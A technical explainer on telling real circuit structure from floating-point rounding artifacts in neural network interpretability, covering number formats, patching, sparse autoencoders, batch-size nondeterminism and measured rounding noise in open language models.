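# Telling genuine circuit structure from floating-point artifacts in neural network interpretability

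## How circuits are extracted and how computers round numbers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs in terms of parts a person can understand. The network contains a very large set of numbers called weights, and running it on an input produces more numbers called activations. Researchers search the weights and activations for meaningful directions and for paths through which one part of the network influences another. The computers they use keep only a limited number of digits of each number and round off the rest.

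This rounding is usually harmless, because the errors are far smaller than anything of interest. Interpretability is more exposed than many fields because many of its findings are small. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew graphs of the influences inside a language model on a single prompt. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so they prune it. With their usual settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses only a fifth of the behaviour explained, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The analyst decides where to stop pruning, and the decision matters a good deal. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graph under many settings and found that the edges kept under every setting formed a circuit about 40 times smaller than the set of edges kept under at least one.

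Researchers eventually find an edge that barely met the threshold for inclusion in the circuit, or a direction in the activations that explains very little of their variance and matches no known concept. Either may be something the network uses, or a rounding artifact that would disappear if the computer had kept more digits.

### What researchers extract

A *feature* is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers take to represent something the network uses in its computation, such as "this text is in French". An *edge* is a measured influence of one component or feature on another, usually with a numerical strength. A *circuit* is a set of components and edges that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

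Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens. At each token position, it keeps a vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The residual stream is therefore a running sum, and rounding errors accumulate in long running sums.

The standard way to measure an influence is *activation patching*, which *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original input, such as "The keys on the table", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The corrupted run uses an altered input, "The key on the table". The patched run repeats the clean run but takes one component's activation from the corrupted run. If the preference for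 "are" drops, that component contributed to it. The measured effect is always a difference between two outputs, and it is often much smaller than either output.

Researchers can apply the same substitution to a single edge by replacing only what one component sends to another. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) tests a model's edges this way and deletes each one whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied ACDC to five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. It used thresholds between about 0.00025 and 0.0016 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the 410-million-parameter model, ACDC tested 80,581 edges and kept 4.3 per cent of them.

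Testing edges one at a time takes at least one run per edge. *Gradient-based attribution* avoids this by estimating the edges' effects from derivatives. Edge attribution patching scores an edge by taking the change in what it carries between the clean and corrupted runs and multiplying that change by the derivative of the output measure with respect to what the edge carries. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, computes the scores of all edges in a single forward and backward pass. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge's strength is a similar product, the activation of the source feature times the derivative of the target feature's input with respect to that activation. Both methods extrapolate in a straight line from one point, so they can be wrong where the network is nonlinear. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), therefore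 treats edge attribution as a way to pick candidates that a researcher must then test.

Finding features takes a separate method, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. The common TopK kind scores every feature, keeps the k highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that the public SAEs on the smallest Pythia model keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token position. The seventeenth feature gets a weight of exactly zero even if it narrowly missed the cutoff, and Li found that its score is often so close that a small change in the activations can move it into the top 16.

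Older tools from statistics and linear algebra also produce directions. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) takes a collection of activation vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values. If the rows of X are n activation vectors with their mean subtracted, the columns of V are the PCA directions, and each squared singular value divided by n − 1 is the variance along the corresponding direction. Given enough samples of 512-coordinate activations, both methods return 512 directions whatever the data,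 without marking where variation in the network gives way to rounding error.

### How a computer stores a number

A *floating-point number* has three parts: a sign, an exponent e and a significand m. Its value is ±m × 2ᵉ, with m at least 1 and less than 2. For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2². The exponent sets the scale, and the significand holds a fixed number of binary digits, p. If a number needs more than p digits, the computer rounds it to a nearby number that fits. Goldberg (1991) points out in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the decimal 0.1 needs infinitely many binary digits, so no binary format holds it exactly.

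A toy format from Higham (2002), in the textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic*, has three binary digits. Between 1 and 2 it contains 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Between 2 and 4 it contains 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and between 4 and 8 only whole numbers. The gap doubles at every power of two. *Machine epsilon*, written ε, is the gap between 1 and the next larger number, and it equals 2¹⁻ᵖ. For a number between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ the gap is ε × 2ᵉ, and this local gap goes by the name *ulp*, for unit in the last place. Rounding to the nearest neighbour moves a number by at most half an ulp, which makes the relative error at most ε/2. (Goldberg gives the name machine epsilon to ε/2, so figures in the literature can differ by a factor of two.)

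*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the precision and range of the formats on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The machine epsilons below follow from those precisions.

| Format | Bits in all | Significand bits | Machine epsilon | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰²² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
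| float32 | 32 | 24 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 19 | 11 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 16 | 11 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.000061 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016 | 448 |

The significand column counts the leading 1, which the computer does not need to store. Most formats also include *subnormal* numbers, which are closer to zero than any normal number and have fewer digits as they approach it. A result too large for the format overflows, usually to infinity. E4M3 has no infinity, so implementations handle overflow in different ways. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, records that one implementation converts an input of 1,000 to 448 while another converts it to NaN ("not a number"), and that the industry standard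 allows both.

Bf16 has the range of float32 but only 8 significand bits, while fp16 has 11 but cannot represent finite values above 65,504. Language models mostly use bf16. Between 1,024 (2¹⁰) and 2,048, neighboring bf16 numbers are 2⁻⁷ × 2¹⁰ = 8 apart, so a residual stream coordinate that has reached 1,024 can increase only to 1,032, 1,040 and so on. Over the same range, the step is 1 in fp16 and about 0.0001 in float32. Activations do get large, and NVIDIA's developer guide *Accuracy Considerations* warns that in some models they grow from layer to layer, especially without normalization layers to limit them.

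### Four ways to lose a number

If a layer adds 3 to that coordinate of 1,024, the exact sum is 1,027, but the nearest bf16 number is 1,024, so the layer's contribution is lost. This is *absorption*, the loss of a small number when it is added to a much larger one. If a hundred layers each add 3 in turn, the coordinate stays at 1,024, although the true total is 1,324. Adding 5 instead gives 1,032, so the layer seems to have contributed 8. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) says that absorption occurs when the smaller number's exponent is at least p below the larger number's. This is exact for hardware that truncates surplus digits. With rounding to nearest, the limit is half a gap, because adding more than that rounds the sum up to the next number. In float32, adding anything up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, to 1 leaves it unchanged.

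*Cancellation* happens when subtraction removes the digits that two numbers have in common, which can expose earlier rounding errors. Goldberg gives an example with three decimal digits, computing b² − 4ac for b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The exact products are 11.1556 and 11.1264, and their difference is 0.0292. Rounded to three digits, the products become 11.2 and 11.1, and their difference is 0.1, more than three times too large. The subtraction is exact, so the error comes entirely from rounding the products. When the two inputs are exact, the subtraction is harmless.

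Activation patching involves this kind of subtraction. Suppose software stores a model's logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens) in bf16, and the correct token's logit is 20.07 in the clean run and 20.06 in the patched run. Between 16 and 32, bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so the clean logit rounds to 20.125 and the patched one to 20. The measured effect is 0.125, which is 12.5 times the true effect of 0.01. If the logits were 20.18 and 20.07, the true effect would be 0.11, but both logits would round to 20.125 and the measured effect would be zero.

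*Underflow* is the loss of a number too small for the format. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is the subnormal 2⁻⁹ (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*), and anything below half of that (2⁻¹⁰, about 0.00098) rounds to zero. *ZYFA* (2026) examines programs that convert attention probabilities, the weights a transformer gives to other tokens, to this format. Without rescaling, a weight of 0.0009 becomes zero, so the token contributes nothing through that attention head, and patching the information that comes from it has no effect.

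Underflow can also cause errors in later steps of a calculation. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) tested a plain implementation on the scores −1,000, −10,000 and −1,000,000. All three exponentials underflowed to zero, so their total was also zero, and dividing zero by zero produced NaN. Subtracting the largest score from every score before exponentiating is mathematically equivalent, but it keeps the total above zero and gives the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0.

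Floating-point addition is not *associative*, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Khattak and Mikaitis had the float64 matrix unit of an NVIDIA A100 chip add 1, 2⁻⁵³ and 2⁻⁵³ in every order. When the unit added the two small numbers first, it got the exact total, 1 + 2⁻⁵². In every other order it got 1, because 1 + 2⁻⁵³ rounds to 1. Similarly, adding 1,024, 4 and 4 in bf16 gives 1,032 if the two 4s are added first and 1,024 otherwise.

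A matrix multiplication in a language model adds up thousands of products to compute each output number, and the software can group them in whatever way suits the hardware. The developers of PyTorch, a library many researchers use to run their networks, warn in *Numerical accuracy* (2026) that mathematically identical calculations may not give bit-for-bit identical results, and that results may also differ between releases and devices. The number of prompts a model processes together can also change the last digits of the results.

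### What "in bf16" can mean

Any large calculation uses three number formats. The *storage format* is used for weights and activations in memory, the *arithmetic format* for the numbers going into each multiplication, and the *accumulation format* for the running total of the products. Programmers call a number format a *dtype*, and the dtype listed for a model usually refers only to its storage format.

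In a typical bf16 model, the hardware multiplies pairs of bf16 numbers, adds the products at close to float32 precision, and rounds the total back to bf16. The products are nearly always exact, because multiplying two 8-bit significands gives at most 16 bits and float32 has room for 24. Rounding happens as the products are added and, much more coarsely, when the total is stored as bf16. PyTorch can also use lower or higher precision than this. A setting that is on by default for bf16 lets the hardware on some chips round partial sums to bf16. PyTorch's basic implementation of attention instead converts bf16 inputs to float32, does the whole calculation in float32, and converts only the result back.

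A float32 model can also run some operations at lower precision. With TF32 enabled, numbers still occupy 32 bits in memory, but the multiplier uses only the first 10 stored bits of each significand, so multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can change its entries. By default, PyTorch enables TF32 for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications.

Accumulation is the hardest of the three to determine. Khattak and Mikaitis had to infer it by feeding chosen inputs to eleven NVIDIA chips and refining software models until they matched the hardware bit for bit. For 16-bit inputs with float32 output, the running total keeps 23 binary places after the point on the V100, 24 on the A100, and 25 on the H100 and B200, and the chips cut off the remaining digits instead of rounding them. For FP8 inputs, the B200 keeps 25 places and the H100 only 13. If the largest product in a group is 1, an H100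 in this mode drops every product below 2⁻¹³, about 0.00012. The H100 also has an instruction that first converts FP8 inputs to fp16 and then adds them with more precision, so two programs with identical weights on identical chips may round differently.

NVIDIA's documentation only partly specifies accumulation precision. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA states that the H100's own FP8 instruction accumulates at between half and single precision, and gives no figure for the corresponding instructions on the B200. It promises at least single precision for a third instruction, but its Ada chips fall short of that, with 13 binary places.

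Researchers often convert a bf16 model to float32 before they analyse it. The conversion doesn't change any weights, because every bf16 number is also a float32 number. But when each layer adds to the residual stream, the values there can now change in steps of 0.0001 instead of steps of 8.

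## What makes a structure genuine or an artifact

In most everyday cases, a structure is genuine if it would still be there in exact arithmetic, and an artifact if it would not. This test can fail because rounding sometimes does more than disturb what a network computes, some networks have no single exact version to compare against, and networks do not use everything that survives in exact arithmetic.

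### A linear network that computes a nonlinear function

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector of constants called biases, and then usually applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. In exact arithmetic, a deep network without the nonlinear function, called a deep linear network, can only compute what one linear layer can, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single layer.

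OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, describes a more capable network of this kind. It had three layers and no nonlinear functions, and its task was to classify MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Its nonlinearity came from underflow. The smallest positive normal number in float32 is 2⁻¹²⁶, and the software library TensorFlow had subnormal numbers switched off for everything except matrix multiplication, so results closer to zero than that became zero in all other operations. The resulting gap between zero and 2⁻¹²⁶ is about eight million times as wide as the gap between 2⁻¹²⁶ and the next number up.

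Foerster's code divides the first layer's output and the later biases by 2¹²⁵, then multiplies the final output by 2¹²⁵. In exact arithmetic, the scaling cancels. In float32, a hidden unit with the unscaled value v is stored as v/2¹²⁵. If v is between −½ and ½, the scaled value has a magnitude below 2⁻¹²⁶ and the unit passes on zero. Otherwise, it passes on v. This is a usable nonlinear function, although the code doesn't include one explicitly.

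Backpropagation, the usual training method, cannot exploit the rounding because it works out derivatives from the formula for each operation, and the formulas here are all linear. Foerster instead used evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and use the resulting changes in score to estimate a direction of improvement. This method uses the network's actual outputs, including the effects of rounding. With backpropagation, the network reached 94 per cent accuracy on the training images and 92 per cent on the test images. With evolution strategies, and activations small enough to fall into the hole, it reached more than 99 per cent and 96.7 per cent.

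The two results differ in training method as well as in arithmetic. The direct test would have been to rerun the second network in float64, where 2⁻¹²⁶ is far above the underflow threshold, but the post does not report doing this. Still, a linear classifier stays linear however one trains it, so it is hard to see what else besides the arithmetic could have produced the improvement. The obvious definition would class the thresholding as an artifact, but any explanation of how this network reads digits has to include it.

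Rounding can also introduce nonlinearity, as underflow does. In *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), Tom Murphy VII trained networks whose activation functions are linear on paper and nonlinear only through rounding, according to the short account in *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025). Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that floating-point networks with no nonlinear activation can match any target function exactly, up to rounding of the target's values, for inputs between −1 and 1. The result covers bf16, fp16 and float32.

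Rounding can also let transformers compute functions they could not compute in exact arithmetic. If a transformer has no positional encoding (the signal that marks each token's position) and computes exactly, shuffling its input tokens shuffles its outputs in the same way. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) shows that floating-point transformers can represent some functions that break this rule, because floating-point sums depend on the order of their terms. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and Foerster had to scale his network deliberately. None of this work shows an ordinary language model using its rounding errors to compute.

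### Pythia-70M in bf16

With ordinary language models, it may also be unclear what the exact version is supposed to be a version of. In *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026) measured the loss of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model often studied in interpretability, on about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It was 4.55 nats in float32, equivalent to choosing among about 95 equally likely tokens, and 6.68 nats in bf16, equivalent to choosing among about 800.

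Salishev and colleagues traced the damage to the logits rather than the weights. When they rounded only the weights to bf16 and did the arithmetic in float32, the loss was 4.56. The logits share a large offset, with a median of 1,061, while the top two typically differ by only 0.73. This offset doesn't affect the softmax, because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, which cancels in the division. But it does make rounding coarser. Near 1,061, bf16 values are 8 apart, so logits of 1,070.4 and 1,069.7 both round to 1,072, and the difference that showed which token the model preferred is lost.

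If the logits fall at random relative to the rounding steps, a gap of 0.73 straddles a rounding boundary only about 9 per cent of the time, and the two tokens tie the other 91 per cent. Straddling a boundary is arguably worse than a tie, because the logits end up 8 apart and the model assigns one token about 3,000 times the probability of the other, when the true ratio is about 2. Salishev and colleagues attribute 1.7 of the 2.1 lost nats to the output projection, the matrix multiplication that produces the logits, and the other 0.4 to attention. The same switch to bf16 changed the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier, by less than half a percentage point.

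Pythia-70M predicts text reasonably well in float32 and badly in bf16, and neither format quite matches the arithmetic used in training, so it is unclear which version should count as "the model". According to a copy of Pythia's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its developers trained every size except the 1-billion-parameter model in mixed precision, using fp16 for some operations and float32 for others. Near 1,061, adjacent fp16 values are 1 apart, so even rounding the logits to fp16 would make the top two equal about a quarter of the time when the gap between them is typical.

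Pythia-70M is an extreme case, but larger models have the same ambiguity. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that developers often evaluate models with float32 accumulation and then serve them to users in bf16, fp16 or FP8. It also reports that rounding the weights of every linear layer in a 28-layer model to the E4M3 format moved the logits by up to about one unit. A shift of that size often changes the top token if it leads by only a fraction of a unit, but not if it leads by several.

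### A definition relative to a reference computation

Researchers can resolve this problem by naming the computation they are explaining. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, faced the same problem in verification, where the aim is to prove that a network behaves safely. They distinguish the theoretical network f(x; θ), a function of real numbers with parameters θ, from the deployed network r(x; θ, ℰ), where ℰ covers the number formats, hardware, software and order of operations. A proof or circuit explanation that is correct for f need not be correct for r.

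The *reference computation* is the chosen set of weights, formats and operations. It can be exact arithmetic on the stored weights, or a bf16 model on a particular chip. A structure is genuine relative to that reference if it is still there when the researcher analyses the reference with ample precision, and if altering it there changes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The arithmetic that runs the network is part of what is being studied, so only the arithmetic of the analysis should become more precise. This definition sorts the ways rounding can produce structure into three classes.

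*Artifacts of the analysis* come from the researcher's calculations, and they disappear when the researcher repeats those calculations more precisely on the same reference. Take the earlier patching example, where a true effect of 0.01 became 0.125 because both logits were in bf16. If the network produces float32 logits and the researcher's script rounds them before subtracting, the extra 0.115 is an artifact. If the network itself rounds its logits to bf16 before selecting a token, 0.125 is the change it produces on that prompt, and a more precise subtraction will give the same result.

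*Lasting structure that rounding caused during training* is genuine because it is in the weights, and running them in exact arithmetic does not remove it. For example, rounding can stop a network from learning partway through training, which leaves the weights as they were at that point. Rounding is then needed to explain how the network came to be that way, but not how it works. To identify this class, a researcher has to retrain at higher precision and compare several random seeds at each precision, because changing the seed also changes the weights.

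*Mechanisms that work through rounding* survive a more precise analysis but disappear when the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Foerster's thresholding is one example. The tied logits of Pythia-70M are another if the reference is the bf16 model. A mechanism does not have to be useful, and any explanation of why that model predicts so badly has to include the rounding of its logits to steps of 8.

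A researcher who doesn't pick the reference in advance can make any artifact count as genuine by choosing a convenient reference afterwards. But the claim then holds only under the conditions of that reference, and most people who publish a circuit mean to claim more. For example, an edge that exists only in bf16 on one chip is a fact about that chip, and a colleague with different hardware has no reason to expect it.

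"The bf16 model" is also too imprecise to serve as a reference. A basic implementation of attention may round the matrix of attention scores to bf16 partway through, while a fused one, which combines the steps, keeps it in float32. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* found that the two implementations agree to within 0.0001 in every logit in float32, but not in bf16. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) shows that the order of summation and small errors in the activation function can change which functions a network can represent, so a full specification has to include both. When the order varies unpredictably between runs, Szász and colleagues define the network's output as the set of all results with a nonzero probability. A structure that appears under only some of those orders is not a property of the reference as a whole.

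### Precision as a scale

In *Dmitry’s Koan*, the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob argues that "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." By precision he means how much of the model's loss an explanation accounts for, not how many digits the computer keeps. At one extreme, simple statistics of three- or four-word sequences account for most of the improvement in loss that a large language model makes over random weights, but nobody thinks they explain the model. At the other extreme, an explanation would have to cover every accident of training. Vaintrob lists noisy data, finite samples, random choices in training and the approximation of one function by another as sources of imprecision that are essentially always present. Rounding would also fit on this list, though he does not include it.

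Vaintrob proposes choosing a scale by *natural degradation*. The researcher samples weights near the trained ones that have a chosen, somewhat higher loss, using an algorithm that alternates ordinary training steps with random noise. Vaintrob expects this to remove circuits that carry a lot of information but contribute little to the loss, such as a memorised quotation, and to keep more general ones. The researcher then repeats the experiment on the degraded copies. A finding that vanishes at the slightest degradation was probably not worth explaining.

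This approach handles Foerster's network well. The thresholding accounts for a large share of the network's accuracy, so it matters at any relevant scale, and there is no need to consider exact arithmetic. The approach also gives a reason to ignore many tiny edges without first finding out where they came from. But it cannot replace a reference computation. If the researcher's script rounds its results badly, it will do so on every degraded copy too, and the artifact may survive the whole series. A real mechanism that operates only on very rare inputs may also contribute almost nothing to the average loss, yet it may be the one that matters for safety.

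Vaintrob's criterion is better for deciding whether a structure is worth explaining than whether it exists. He presents it as a proposal for experiments. He concedes that loss may not be the best measure of precision and that better scales probably exist for many purposes.

### Errors that look like rounding

Much misleading structure has causes other than rounding, and a researcher who blames rounding will waste time on number formats. Four kinds of it are easy to mistake for rounding artifacts.

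*Sampling error* arises because the researcher measures a finite number of inputs. Two unrelated features measured at 1,000 independent token positions will typically show a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative, since the standard error is roughly 1/√1,000. Computing the correlation in float64 gives more correct digits but doesn't remove it. The correlation changes with a new set of prompts and shrinks as the sample grows.

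*Interference* arises when a network packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so unrelated features end up with connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied the model's matrices together to get the direct influence of each token or feature on each other one, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights".

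The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which looks like a word completion, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues scored each weight by its *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much the output probabilities change without it, and its *helpfulness*, the average rise in loss when they remove it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it, and its small effect made the predictions worse. Across the whole model, deleting the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

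Exact arithmetic would reproduce the "utions" weight. The weight is part of the calculation but serves no purpose, which is why the definition above also requires that altering a structure change the behaviour. Researchers can identify interference by measuring what a weight does on real text. Size alone is a poor guide, although Turner and colleagues found that, for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the helpful ones.

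*Off-distribution patching* can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Vaintrob describes this as introducing "alien" behaviour into the network, and notes that patching generally degrades performance for this reason. The resulting effects can be large and repeatable, and will persist in float64, but may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary text. A researcher can check by taking the replacement activation from a different or more closely matched prompt. If the effect depends heavily on which prompt supplies the activation, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

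Finally, the *formula may be wrong*. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *rib (LIB)*, a code library for the Local Interaction Basis, a method that chooses new directions in each layer and draws the edges between them. The library offers several formulas for choosing the directions. Its developers warn in the README that with one formula, "(1-0)*alpha", the quantities called Lambdas are "technically wrong", and that it "Can and does produce stray edges." They describe another, based on the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of one layer's outputs with respect to its inputs), as the most up-to-date and "possibly correct version".

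The developers attribute these stray edges to the formula, not the number format, so more digits would only give a more accurate value of the wrong quantity. A researcher can catch an error like this by running the method on a small hand-built network whose true edges are known, or by deriving the edges a second way and comparing the results.

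## How much rounding noise there is inside a language model

To judge whether a small effect could be a rounding error, a researcher needs to know how large the model's rounding errors are. One way to find out is to run the same prompt in two ways that are mathematically equivalent but round differently, and compare the activations. Changing the *batch size*, the number of prompts the model processes together, is often enough to change the rounding.

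### Why batch size changes the activations

A graphics processor (GPU) runs each operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication, as a small program called a *kernel*, and spreads the work over many cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the unpredictable order in which cores finish rarely causes results to vary, though people often blame it. Multiplying the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results to the last bit. A model's forward pass, the computation from prompt to output, normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

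A model's results can vary with batch size because kernels divide their sums differently. With many prompts in a batch, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial totals at the end. One core might add all 4,096 products of a sum in a large batch, while two cores might each add half of them in a small one. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the two totals can differ. This affects normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a transformer that add up many numbers.

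Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. This example is extreme because the products being summed are as large as a million and mostly cancel, which makes the rounding errors easier to see. Differences inside real models are far smaller.

Rounding differences can change what models write. They can depend on the batch size, which on a public server depends on how many other people are using the model. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

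All 1,000 answers were identical with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add each prompt's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for serving models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists both batch size and the size of the blocks in which a kernel works as factors that change the order of addition, and notes that outputs can vary with the number of GPUs that share the model.

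### What the software settings do

Many researchers turn on PyTorch's deterministic mode to make their results reproducible. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), this mode makes repeated calls with the same inputs give the same result on the same machine and PyTorch release. It doesn't guarantee the same result on other devices or releases, or with another implementation of attention, and it doesn't make kernels batch-invariant.

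Rounding errors can be the same on every run, so getting identical numbers twice doesn't show that a script has no noise. If the script runs the clean prompts in batches of 16 and the patched prompts one at a time, part of the measured effect will come from the difference in batch size, and that part will recur on every rerun.

Deterministic mode matters more for gradient-based attribution, which needs a backward pass to compute derivatives. PyTorch's fast attention implementations are deterministic in the forward pass but by default not in the backward pass, so two identical attribution runs can give slightly different edge scores. Deterministic mode fixes this unless the researcher has set it only to warn about nondeterministic operations, which then still run.

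Other settings lower the precision without visible sign. One line elsewhere in a program can enable TF32 for every matrix multiplication. The noise in a nominally float32 model is then probably closer to that of fp16, which has as many significand bits as TF32. In bf16 models, PyTorch rounds partial sums by default. Researchers can turn this rounding off, and the same setting can also stop kernels from splitting the sums.

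Rounding error can also depend on the hardware. On AMD's MI300 chips, TF32 multiplication always rounds the running total down, which adds a small negative bias. Averaging over many prompts shrinks random rounding errors but not a bias like this.

### Measurements in three models

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured rounding noise in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model in float32, bf16 and fp16 at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, with deterministic mode on. The prompts were film reviews, text messages and general-knowledge questions. Khatri recorded the residual stream after the third layer and at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the model's depth, for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

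The measure of noise is the *relative change*, ‖a − b‖/‖a‖, where a and b are the activation vectors for the same prompt in two runs. The table shows the effect of changing only the batch size. The activation changes are medians for each model, and the fp16 row leaves out Gemma, which failed in that format.

| Format | Relative change at the last prompt token | Prompts with a different first generated token | Prompts with a different 20th token |
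|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.005 (Gemma) to 0.013 (Llama) | 2.1% | 25% |
| fp16 | 0.0013 (Qwen) to 0.0017 (Llama) | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | 0 (Llama, Qwen) to 0.0000005 (Gemma) | 0 | 0 |

In Llama and Qwen, the noise was about eight times smaller in fp16 than in bf16, as rounding should produce, because fp16 has three more significand bits and 2³ = 8. In both formats, a typical coordinate moved by two to four of that format's steps. Each batch size also seems to produce a new set of rounding errors. Activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 differed about as much as those at 4 and 8, but they would have differed more if activations drifted steadily with batch size.

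In Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bf16 did (0.0049 against 0.0044). The batch size change also had the larger effect in Llama and Qwen, but their float32 weights did not fit on the L4 chip that Khatri used for everything else, so those runs were on an A100. For these two models, comparisons between float32 and the other formats therefore also involve a change of GPU. The comparisons between batch sizes do not have this problem. However, in float32, Llama and Qwen gave bit-identical activations on the A100 while Gemma did not on the L4, and this difference could come from the models or the chips.

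### Whether the noise grows with depth

Rounding errors hardly compounded across layers in Khatri's measurements, even though every layer rounds its results. The noise typically grew by 1 per cent per block, and later blocks were only about 1.6 times noisier than the third. Growth of 10 per cent per block would have multiplied the noise by about 16 between Llama's third block and its last. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a method for finding errors in distributed training, similarly reports that relative errors in a bf16 GPT model and in Llama stayed within a small multiple of machine epsilon.

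Other architectures could behave differently. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives a worst-case bound on the error that depends on the size of the weights and on how the residual stream grows.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The team added tiny perturbations to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B in float32. Some vanished completely, and others grew enormously relative to their original size, in what the paper calls an avalanche starting in the early layers. Khatri's measurements start after the third block, so they would miss any earlier growth.

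The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰ survives rounding, it moves some number by a whole float32 step. Later sums then round differently, and the final activations change by roughly the usual amount of float32 noise. Dividing that small change by 10⁻¹⁰ gives a huge amplification factor. In Llama, the largest change Islam and colleagues report in the final vector had a length of about 0.0001 on one set of prompts and 0.015 on another.

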